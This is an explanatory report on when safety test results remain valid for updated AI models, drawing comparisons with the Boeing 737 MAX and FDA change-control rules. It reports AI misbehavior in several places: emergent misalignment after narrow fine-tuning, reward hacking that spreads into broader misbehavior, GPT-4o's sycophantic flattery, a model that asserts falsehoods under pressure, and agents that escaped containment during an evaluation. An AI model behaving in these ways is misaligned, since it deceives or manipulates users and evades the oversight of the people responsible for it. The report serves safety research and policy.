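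It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the leading commercial models. In the experiments, models learned one task at a time from at most a few thousand examples, whereas a commercial update may combine many kinds of training. Leakage fell slightly as the models got larger in the medical experiments but not in the news-filing ones.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Leakage counts changed answers, whether or not they are dangerous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that an update could also spread harmful behavior well beyond its subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4o then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects,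 although nothing of the kind had appeared in the training data.

According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to the intention that the examples imply, since the code in the educational version is nearly identical to the original.

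The original figures probably overstated how often this happens. The best-known result, misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, came from eight questions the researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger replication with 240 prompts, covering GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared the two versions. For one prompt, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down and shooting them.

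The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and 3 more showed it in one. Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, so results from the smaller models are weak evidence that larger ones would be unaffected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The training data may explain part of the difference, because other researchers have found stronger effects from bad medical advice than from insecure code.

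Wider misbehavior also depended on how long training continued. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant sign of wider misbehavior, but its behavior deteriorated sharply after that. In five of seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the problem by stopping early and still keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, avoiding it meant keeping only 75 and 87 percent. Developers can therefore often prevent the problem if they test unrelated behavior during training as well as progress on the task.

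A developer that repeated only its standard safety tests might miss this effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, and it began to give harmful answers to innocent questions. A common benchmark for whether models comply with harmful requests gave no strong signal, because the model's handling of those requests had changed little.

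Rao and colleagues also showed that researchers can easily misjudge a repair. Training on just 40 examples of good advice seemed to fix the model and protect it against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. They concluded that the phenomenon is real but less robust than earlier work had suggested.

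Researchers have not settled why such narrow training has broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* proposes that the training activates a character already latent in the original model. Suppressing the corresponding internal pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause misalignment in those models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that researchers have supported their rival explanations with different models and data, so no one has been able to test them against each other.

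Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code or bad advice. They are more likely to reward a model for cheating on a task during ordinary training without noticing. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which rewarding cheating led to broader misbehavior, even though the tasks were harmless.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, but the update still made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

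OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded responses like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

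The combined model went through several kinds of review:

- **Automated tests** of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** talked to it at length. Some said that its behavior felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style.

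None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its rules for the model's behavior explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its research on the problem was not yet part of the release process. A few experts were uneasy about the update, but the company released it on the basis of favorable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

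The user trial was weak evidence about flattery, because people may like being flattered. It measured something close to what the thumbs-up signal had rewarded, so it was likely to favor the behavior that the training had strengthened. The experts were the only independent check, and OpenAI had no rule for letting their impressions block a release.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

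OpenAI had run its tests on the new model, so the mistake here was not reusing old results. But the company had chosen tests for problems it already knew how to measure, and repeating them could show little more than whether the update had made those problems worse. Testing each adjustment separately also could not reveal their combined effect.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release and to give more weight to what testers notice.

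### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Developers often start testing before they finish training. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints of some models instead of the versions it released. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relayed the report, a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

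Testers also had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. And OpenAI had reportedly run some of its most demanding tests, in which specialists fine-tune a model to see how much it could help with biological weapons, only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for the newer models. These results are weaker evidence about a new model than tests of a late checkpoint, because a result from a less capable model cannot show that a more capable one is safe.

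Zvi Mowshowitz had already made a similar complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that much of the data OpenAI published with its o1 model did not come from the version it released.

Whether a checkpoint is close enough depends on how much training remains and on what the test measures. If a checkpoint falls far short of a dangerous capability, a little more training is unlikely to close the gap. Results about behavior are less likely to hold, because the last stages of training often aim to change it. OpenAI's answer would be more persuasive if it had published a comparison of the two versions. The DeepSeek experiment shows the danger, since the checkpoint at step 8 had learned nearly the whole task but behaved much better than the final model. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS also went out of date when the company strengthened the function after analyzing it.

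Some developers now specify which version of a model they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise. Outside evaluators may still receive a different version, such as one without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Testing that version makes sense for finding out the most a model could do, but the results do not describe how the released model behaves.

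Products that use the same trained model can behave differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable has additional safeguards for the general public. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved the model's responses to harmful requests. A company can change these instructions at any time without retraining the model, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night.

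Scores also depend on the model's settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores are the best the model achieves at any level of effort, and may differ slightly from what most users get in ChatGPT. OpenAI discloses this. The highest score is the right one to report for a test of dangerous capabilities, but on tests of quality it may make the ordinary product look better than it is.

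In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can tell which model a published evaluation describes. They define a silent update as a change that the provider does not disclose and that materially affects what users experience. The change can be to the model, the system prompt, the safety filters or the software that decides which model answers a request. They scored nine companies that offer access to their own models, using 29 questions about public documents, terms of service and ordinary access.

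| What outsiders could find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates on models | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to match the model in use to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of the companies therefore published substantial safety results, but none let an outsider confirm that those results described the model it was serving. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface see dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the results.

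Anthropic came closest to showing that its tests describe the model people use. It names fixed versions, and it says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the tests used the final version. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders must also rely on Anthropic's statement that the model answering a request is the one it tested.

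An AI model can change many times under the same name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. It listed them in a public changelog, but a customer who never read it could have relied on a safety test of a model that had since been replaced. Companies that run chatbots were less open, and none of the seven to which the question applied disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

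Outsiders could try to answer this question by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that either ban benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language that might cover it.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what outsiders can verify, so their finding of zero out of nine does not show that any company served a different model from the one it tested. A company with excellent internal records would still score zero if it kept them private. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence afterward. The standard is also strict, since naming the right version is not enough to meet it.

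It is possible to check whether a model has changed since it was tested. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can record the hash and later use it to confirm that the files are the same. If the model is secret, outsiders would still have to trust the developer to report the hash honestly, or send an auditor to check. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for disclosing changes and repeating tests.

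### What version numbers reveal

In recent AI model releases, the size of the version number change, such as 5 to 5.1 or 5 to 6, does not reliably indicate whether most old test results still apply.

Some whole-number releases have been no more capable overall than models their developers had already built. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that does not advance the company's overall capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Both may still differ considerably from their direct predecessors, so being no more capable than an existing model does not make their predecessors' test results valid for them. It mainly makes them less likely to introduce a danger that the company has not already assessed in a stronger model.

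GPT-6 Astra better fits the expectation that a new major version number marks a large change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it a significant step up in cybersecurity and the first of the company's models to reach the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But GPT-5.3-Codex, numbered as a minor revision, had already reached the level below, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update had no new number.

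Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much can change in a release numbered one decimal higher. It outperformed Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests. On some coding tests, the public version matched or exceeded Fable 5 at about half the cost per task. Its safety results moved in different directions:

- It showed less misaligned behavior overall than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit.
- It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.
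- It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often agreeing to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.
- It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

Someone relying on the Mythos 5 results would have been roughly right about the new version's behavior in longer conversations, but would have overestimated its overall misalignment and missed some of the other changes. Anthropic found these differences by testing the new version.

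Capability scores are a better guide than version numbers, but they can miss differences that matter in use. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with nearly equal headline scores. People found the differences by using the models, particularly on long tasks. These were rival models, not successive versions of one, but a developer likewise cannot infer from a small change in score that an updated model behaves like the old one.

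## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds better for the companies than for their products. Boeing and the leading AI developers face strong rivals, produce most of the safety evidence about their own products, and sometimes change a product after analyzing its safety. But engineers can often confine the effects of a change to one part of an aircraft, whereas further training can alter any of a model's behaviors. AI developers can also repeat many tests cheaply and, if they host the model themselves, withdraw a bad update within days.

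### What AI researchers take from aviation

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the most direct arguments from the MAX to AI. It uses the concept of the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's boosters, but each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted a delay had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

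Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind it: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They see all four in AI development. They argue that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, even as capabilities increase. They therefore want each more capable generation to have its own safety evidence, independent of how earlier models fared.

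*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAX mostly to illustrate weak oversight, and uses Challenger to make its point about relying on earlier success. The MAX supports that point too, because, according to the paper, Boeing argued to regulators that the record of MCAS on the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX, although the two versions of MCAS had important differences.

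An absence of disasters is evidence of safety, and its strength can be calculated, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling that inference logically invalid. If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* times per hour, provided that conditions stay the same. The 737's speed trim system had 200 million hours of safe operation, which gives a limit of about one failure in 67 million hours. That is good enough for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one, which must be rarer than one in a billion hours. The version of MCAS that Boeing put on the MAX had no hours of operation to count when the airplane entered service.

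Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, draws a more technical lesson from DO-330, the standard for approving software tools used to certify aircraft. If neither a tool nor its working environment has changed, its approval stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the applicant must work out which parts of the old approval still hold and renew the rest. The old approval lapses by default, and even a small change requires a new one if it affects what the tool's results are supposed to establish.

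Zietsman does not think aviation's software rules can govern AI models themselves, because nobody can trace a model's behavior back to written requirements as engineers do with conventional code. Zietsman proposes applying the principle behind those rules to the documents that govern a model, such as its system prompt. Zietsman had five AI models score 34 such documents, and they found none that stated when it would need review. Zietsman designed the scoring method, which is a weakness, but this result probably does not depend much on it.

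In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent audits of AI companies. An audit's conclusions would remain valid only while its assumptions held, including those about the model version, its safety settings and how the company provides it. The paper cites a similar principle in aviation, where an approved organization must seek an amendment if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But the paper acknowledges that developers may update AI systems far more often than other regulated products, and that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

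Earlier writers mostly cited the MAX to argue against self-regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) criticized the FAA for delegating work to people Boeing managed, and proposed independent private regulators under government oversight. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied the House committee's findings about pressure, concealment and conflicts of interest to AI. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) made the same argument less precisely, and described MCAS as an autopilot, although it operated only with the autopilot off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drew a narrower engineering lesson, that no safety decision should rest on a single unvalidated input.

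Most of these lessons would apply equally to an all-new airplane. The argument specific to derivatives is that a good record may not carry over to a changed product.

### How closely the companies' situations match

Competition is the clearest parallel. Boeing launched the MAX within six weeks of losing part of American Airlines' order to Airbus, and its strategy required a faster production schedule than any in its history, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. AI companies move faster still. The MAX took more than five years from launch to certification, whereas Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4. But competition committed Boeing to an old airframe for the life of the MAX, while an AI developer can replace its model within months. Rushing is therefore more likely to shorten the developer's testing than to tie it to an old design.

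It is harder to show that competition has eroded safety standards in AI. Barkett and colleagues admit that the signs they cite, such as safety researchers' resignations and companies' revised safety policies, would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that revisions prompted by new safety findings would indicate learning, while revisions prompted by competitors' moves would indicate normalization. The record is ambiguous so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all replaced numerical triggers with looser wording, which is consistent with normalization, but the old numbers were also hard to defend scientifically.

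Boeing had a documented reason to play down what was new about the MAX. The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, which a former FAA engineer quoted in testimony to the US Senate, recorded a concern that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact" (Jacobsen, 2024).

Like aircraft manufacturers, AI developers can save effort by treating a release as minor, but the saving usually depends more on their judgment of what the model can do than on its name. They are probably less tempted to understate a change, because they lack one of Boeing's main commercial incentives. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining thousands of pilots, whereas most people can use a new chatbot without any training.

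AI compares badly even with the MAX on self-assessment. The FAA says it has never allowed companies to certify their own aircraft, Aerospace Testing International reported, and the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA were legally acting on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless write that Boeing self-certified 96 percent of the MAX's parts. That is hard to reconcile with the Special Committee's finding that the FAA initially kept most of the certification plans, though it later delegated more of the work. The internal survey figures that Brundage and colleagues cite are more informative: 39 percent of employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

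Most AI developers lack even this flawed arrangement. The employees who assess a model act for the company, and usually nobody outside the company has to approve its release. But the EU's AI Office has some power to intervene, and Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

Outside evaluators also need enough expertise to challenge the developer, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to challenge Boeing. Barkett and colleagues argue that the gap in expertise between evaluators and developers widens every year in AI, because people acquire that expertise by building the most advanced models. Private auditors could offer higher salaries than a government, but they have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine pay them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites the credit-rating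 agencies, which took fees from the issuers of securities they rated and gave top ratings to many that collapsed in 2008.

The closest technical parallel is a safety analysis that falls behind the design, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. So far, though, there is better evidence that outdated analysis is a risk for AI than that it has caused harm. Even with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI missed the problem because its tests had a gap, not because they were out of date.

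### How far a change can spread

Many parts of an aircraft have little effect on one another, but a model's answers on every subject depend on the same weights. Fine-tuning a model even on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken its safety training, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper about companies and individuals who modify other developers' models.

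Reusing old test results is riskier for an updated model than for an unchanged aircraft part, but the difference is one of degree. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors became far more dangerous even though the sensors themselves hadn't changed, and Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. AI products also have some separable parts. For example, a developer can replace a filter that blocks harmful answers without retraining the model, and can then focus testing on what the new filter lets through.

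Failures are also harder to recognize in a model. An engineer can inspect a seal and measure its erosion, as Barkett and colleagues note, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is normal or a warning. They conclude that this increases the danger. It also makes their claim of gradual drift toward failure harder to test, because people may disagree about what counts as a warning.

### The cost of repeating a test

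Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) describes engineers completing tens of thousands of hours of analysis to prove that the systems on the MAX 10 are safe. No manufacturer would want to repeat that work for a minor change.

An AI developer can rerun an automated test at comparatively little cost. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for AI modeled on FAA type certification. Under this system, a developer that fine-tuned a model during approval would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests already done. According to the proposal, many tests are expensive to create but cheap to run again.

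The case for relying on a predecessor's results is weaker for AI models than for aircraft. Boeing could reasonably argue that repeating old analyses would waste money, but an AI developer often cannot, because it can check directly which behavior an update has changed instead of predicting it.

Cheap tests have limits. Trials with human experts are still slow, and repeating the same tests will not reveal a problem that none of them measures. A company may also learn to pass a known test without making its product safer. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. It warns that AI companies could find new ways to cheat because regulators have a limited understanding of how models work.

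Testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organization's systems. Developers therefore need some evidence about a new version before they can test it safely, and they may have to take that evidence from an earlier model.

### Staged release and withdrawal

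The MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, while OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week. A developer that hosts its own model can also release an update to a small group first and stop if something goes wrong. These are good reasons to require less evidence before a minor update to a hosted model than before a change to an airliner.

But harm can spread faster than a company reacts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers in 2012. The eighth still contained an old, dormant function, which a repurposed setting reactivated. Nobody acted on 97 automated alerts sent before the market opened, and the firm then lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. As with the MAX, the danger came from an interaction between new and old parts of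 the system.

A staged release also offers little protection if each stage goes ahead by default. Barkett and colleagues would require positive evidence of safety before each expansion, and would give the power to stop a release to people independent of those who decide to ship it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of this control. The FAA can ground an airliner, but nobody can recall every copy of the weights. Other people can then make the model more capable or remove its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research in which most of the enhancements studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The case for a thorough assessment before release is therefore stronger for published weights than for aircraft.

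### Binding standards and outside regulators

Aviation standards have dates and numbers, so outsiders can tell when a derivative aircraft keeps an old one. They could find out, for example, which parts of the alerting standard the MAX did not have to meet. When an AI developer loosens its own threshold, outsiders usually have no independent standard for measuring how much protection it has given up.

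The EU goes further than most jurisdictions. Besides setting rules for general-purpose models, its AI Act calls for a new assessment when a "substantial modification" affects whether a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, complies with the law. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that relevant changes can include new training data, different accuracy or a new way for people to oversee the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act treats changes differently if the provider determined them in advance.

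AI developers face less outside constraint than Boeing did because they have few binding standards to meet, but this also makes the MAX a less exact precedent. Critics of the MAX complain that it did not have to meet some newer standards, and that complaint cannot apply to a new AI model where no such standards exist.

Good standards would also be harder to write for AI. Many aviation rules came from accidents, and people broadly agree on what a safe flight is. AI researchers disagree about which dangers deserve attention, so a rule written now might entrench one side's mistakes. Kroll and colleagues reject worries about hypothetical future systems as a distraction from present harms, while developers' safety frameworks focus on catastrophic risks.

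Aviation's methods of learning from accidents may transfer to AI more easily than its design standards. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate incidents, but it concludes that none of its three comparisons, including aviation, offers a complete template for AI.

### The case for building on earlier work

Aviation became very safe while manufacturers relied heavily on derivatives. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The count excludes the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign. Still, most other derivatives have flown for decades without a comparable failure. Designing each aircraft from scratch would have meant giving up designs whose faults engineers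 already understood.

AI developers can also benefit from earlier work. They may know a great deal about the weaknesses of a model that millions of people have used, and an update is often the quickest way to fix those weaknesses. If every update required a full assessment, developers would have reason to delay fixes as well as risky changes.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies' use of AI, warns that requiring full procedures for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. It proposes reserving full procedures for changes that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), a study of AI medical devices, notes that never updating a model can also compromise patient safety. It identified only six devices that manufacturers had updated by retraining the model.

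Expensive reviews also give companies a reason to disguise large changes as small ones, as the 2013 minutes suggest. If the FAA had required more work for new functions, Boeing would have had more reason to present MCAS as an old one. AI developers could similarly evade a numerical trigger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that they could stop fine-tuning just below a limit on computing power, or structure their training runs to stay under it.

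Even so, the same paper treats aviation as an example to follow. It suggests minimal oversight for minor updates to AI models and a full re-evaluation for major ones. That is sensible in principle, but someone must first decide which updates are minor, and the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to judge whether it was a minor change.

These are convincing reasons not to treat every new version as an entirely new model, but weaker reasons to rely on old test results, because checking whether such results still hold often costs an AI developer much less than it would have cost Boeing.

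## What would a changed-product rule for AI models require?

A changed-product rule for AI would have to settle which earlier model to compare a new version with, what kind of change requires new tests, which old results a developer may keep, and who decides. Researchers have proposed answers to each question, and US medical device law already contains several of those answers. The most workable design would compare each version with the last fully assessed model, use several triggers for new tests instead of one, and limit those tests to the risks a change could affect. Someone other than the developer would also have to check the changes the developer calls minor.

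### The comparison point

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then makes four releases, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The rule requires a new full assessment after a fourfold increase, the threshold Anthropic once used.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
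| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, none will ever reach the threshold. If it compares each release with a fixed reference model, the fourth will pass the threshold, because 1.5<sup>4</sup> is about 5.1. Smaller steps of 1.2 times per release would only postpone the assessment to the eighth release.

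The fourth release becomes the new reference model once the developer has fully assessed it. The rule must therefore define a full assessment strictly, or a developer could reset the count with a cursory one.

US medical device law handles the choice of baseline well. A manufacturer can often market a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires the comparison to be with the version that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared or approved, not one the manufacturer later changed under a plan agreed in advance. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Aviation's proposed reference design works on a similar principle.

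Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor still helps the developer find which update introduced a problem. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers to test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and AI developers could do the same.

### What should trigger new tests

Effective compute is a poor guide to behavior, so a rule needs other triggers too. Abraham and Bucknall propose three, each with its own duty, to replace vague terms such as "material change". The last column of the table lists the errors each trigger seems likely to produce.

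| Trigger | What activates it | What the developer must do | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation | Misses abilities that no test measures; reacts to harmless improvements |
| Behavioral drift | A large enough change in the model's pattern of responses to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | Misses rare but serious changes; reacts to changes in style |
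| Component | Any change to the system prompt, safety filters, tools, computing budget for each answer or other parts around the model | Disclose the change within a fixed period | Misses changes to the model itself; produces many trivial notices |

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why a drift trigger is useful. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a capability trigger would probably have missed the problem. Comparing the old and new models' replies to thousands of ordinary messages might have revealed it. But under the proposal, if only the drift trigger had been met, OpenAI would just have had to update its documentation. When the drift is large, the developer should also have to find out what changed and test it.

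The component trigger doesn't require anyone to measure an effect, since a developer knows when it has edited a system prompt or added a tool. But it has a similar weakness, because disclosure is not enough for some of these changes. If a developer connects a model to a payment system, the model can do new kinds of harm even though its weights and test scores stay the same.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring drift much as Usama and Qadir measured leakage, as the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes. The outcome is the type of response the system chooses, such as answering, declining, referring the request to a person or authorizing an action. The developer estimates this share on a permanent set of requests and also tests each update on fresh requests that reflect changing conditions. Drift is not necessarily bad, but someone should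 inspect the requests where it occurs. The measure cannot detect a change from a good answer to a bad one, because both count as answering, so the developer must score the content separately.

Abbas and colleagues define this measure for consecutive versions, so a second calculation against the reference model is needed to show how far small changes have accumulated. Each sensitive subject also needs its own limit. If suicide-related requests made up 0.5 percent of the total, an update could change the outcome of every one of them and still meet an overall limit of 1 percent.

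Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and acknowledge that companies might train models to do well on the reference tests while behavior changes in ways the tests don't measure. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, would reduce but not eliminate this problem. Their system also applies mainly to models that the developer hosts.

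A model can become more dangerous without changing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that people may discover new ways around its safeguards, or the parts of a harmful plan that do not involve AI may become easier. Aviation's Changed Product Rule applies only when a manufacturer changes the product. An AI rule would also need scheduled reviews and a duty to reassess a model when new evidence undermines an earlier result.

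### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe how a developer can maintain one as a model changes. After each update, the developer must again support the claim that the system is acceptably safe, using four kinds of evidence:

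- The developer followed a formal procedure for making changes and reversing them.
- The new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests.
- Continuing measurements of safety remain within limits that the developer declared beforehand.
- Records show that someone re-examined and approved the updated case.

Each result has a date and a link to the version that produced it. Such a link could have shown that the 737 MAX's stabilizer safety assessment was out of date.

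Finding no statistically significant decline may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose the old model complied with 4 of 200 harmful requests and the new one complied with 8. That difference is not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a true increase of nearly 5 percentage points. A safer rule would make the developer declare the largest acceptable increase in advance and then show that the true increase is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for comparing an AI system with the people or software it replaces. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the update in this example would fail.

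The rule's effect then depends on the limit it sets. In a case study by Lee and colleagues, an AI system replaced one of two people who scored bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 2.8 percent with the AI system and 3.0 percent with two people. However, the threshold for acceptance was 5 percent, two-thirds above the human figure. The permitted increases also accumulate unless the developer compares each version with the reference model.

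### Changes declared in advance

A developer can avoid some repeated reviews by getting a plan for a series of changes approved before making them. Congress authorized such plans for medical devices in December 2022. Once its plan is approved, a manufacturer can make the updates it covers without a new marketing application for each, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

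The plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how it will make and test them, including the data it will use and the results each change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

For example, the maker of a program that reads medical scans might plan to retrain it on more scans of the same kind or to support another brand of scanner. Every change must keep the program within its intended use, so the plan could not cover turning it into a test for an unrelated disease. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

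The manufacturer must keep its test data separate from its training data. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and abandon the change. A significant change outside the plan, or one that does not follow the protocol, will probably need a new submission. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal.

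The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider specified a change at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment. This provision does not cover general-purpose models as such. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of these models to describe planned changes, but describing a change does not excuse them from assessing the update.

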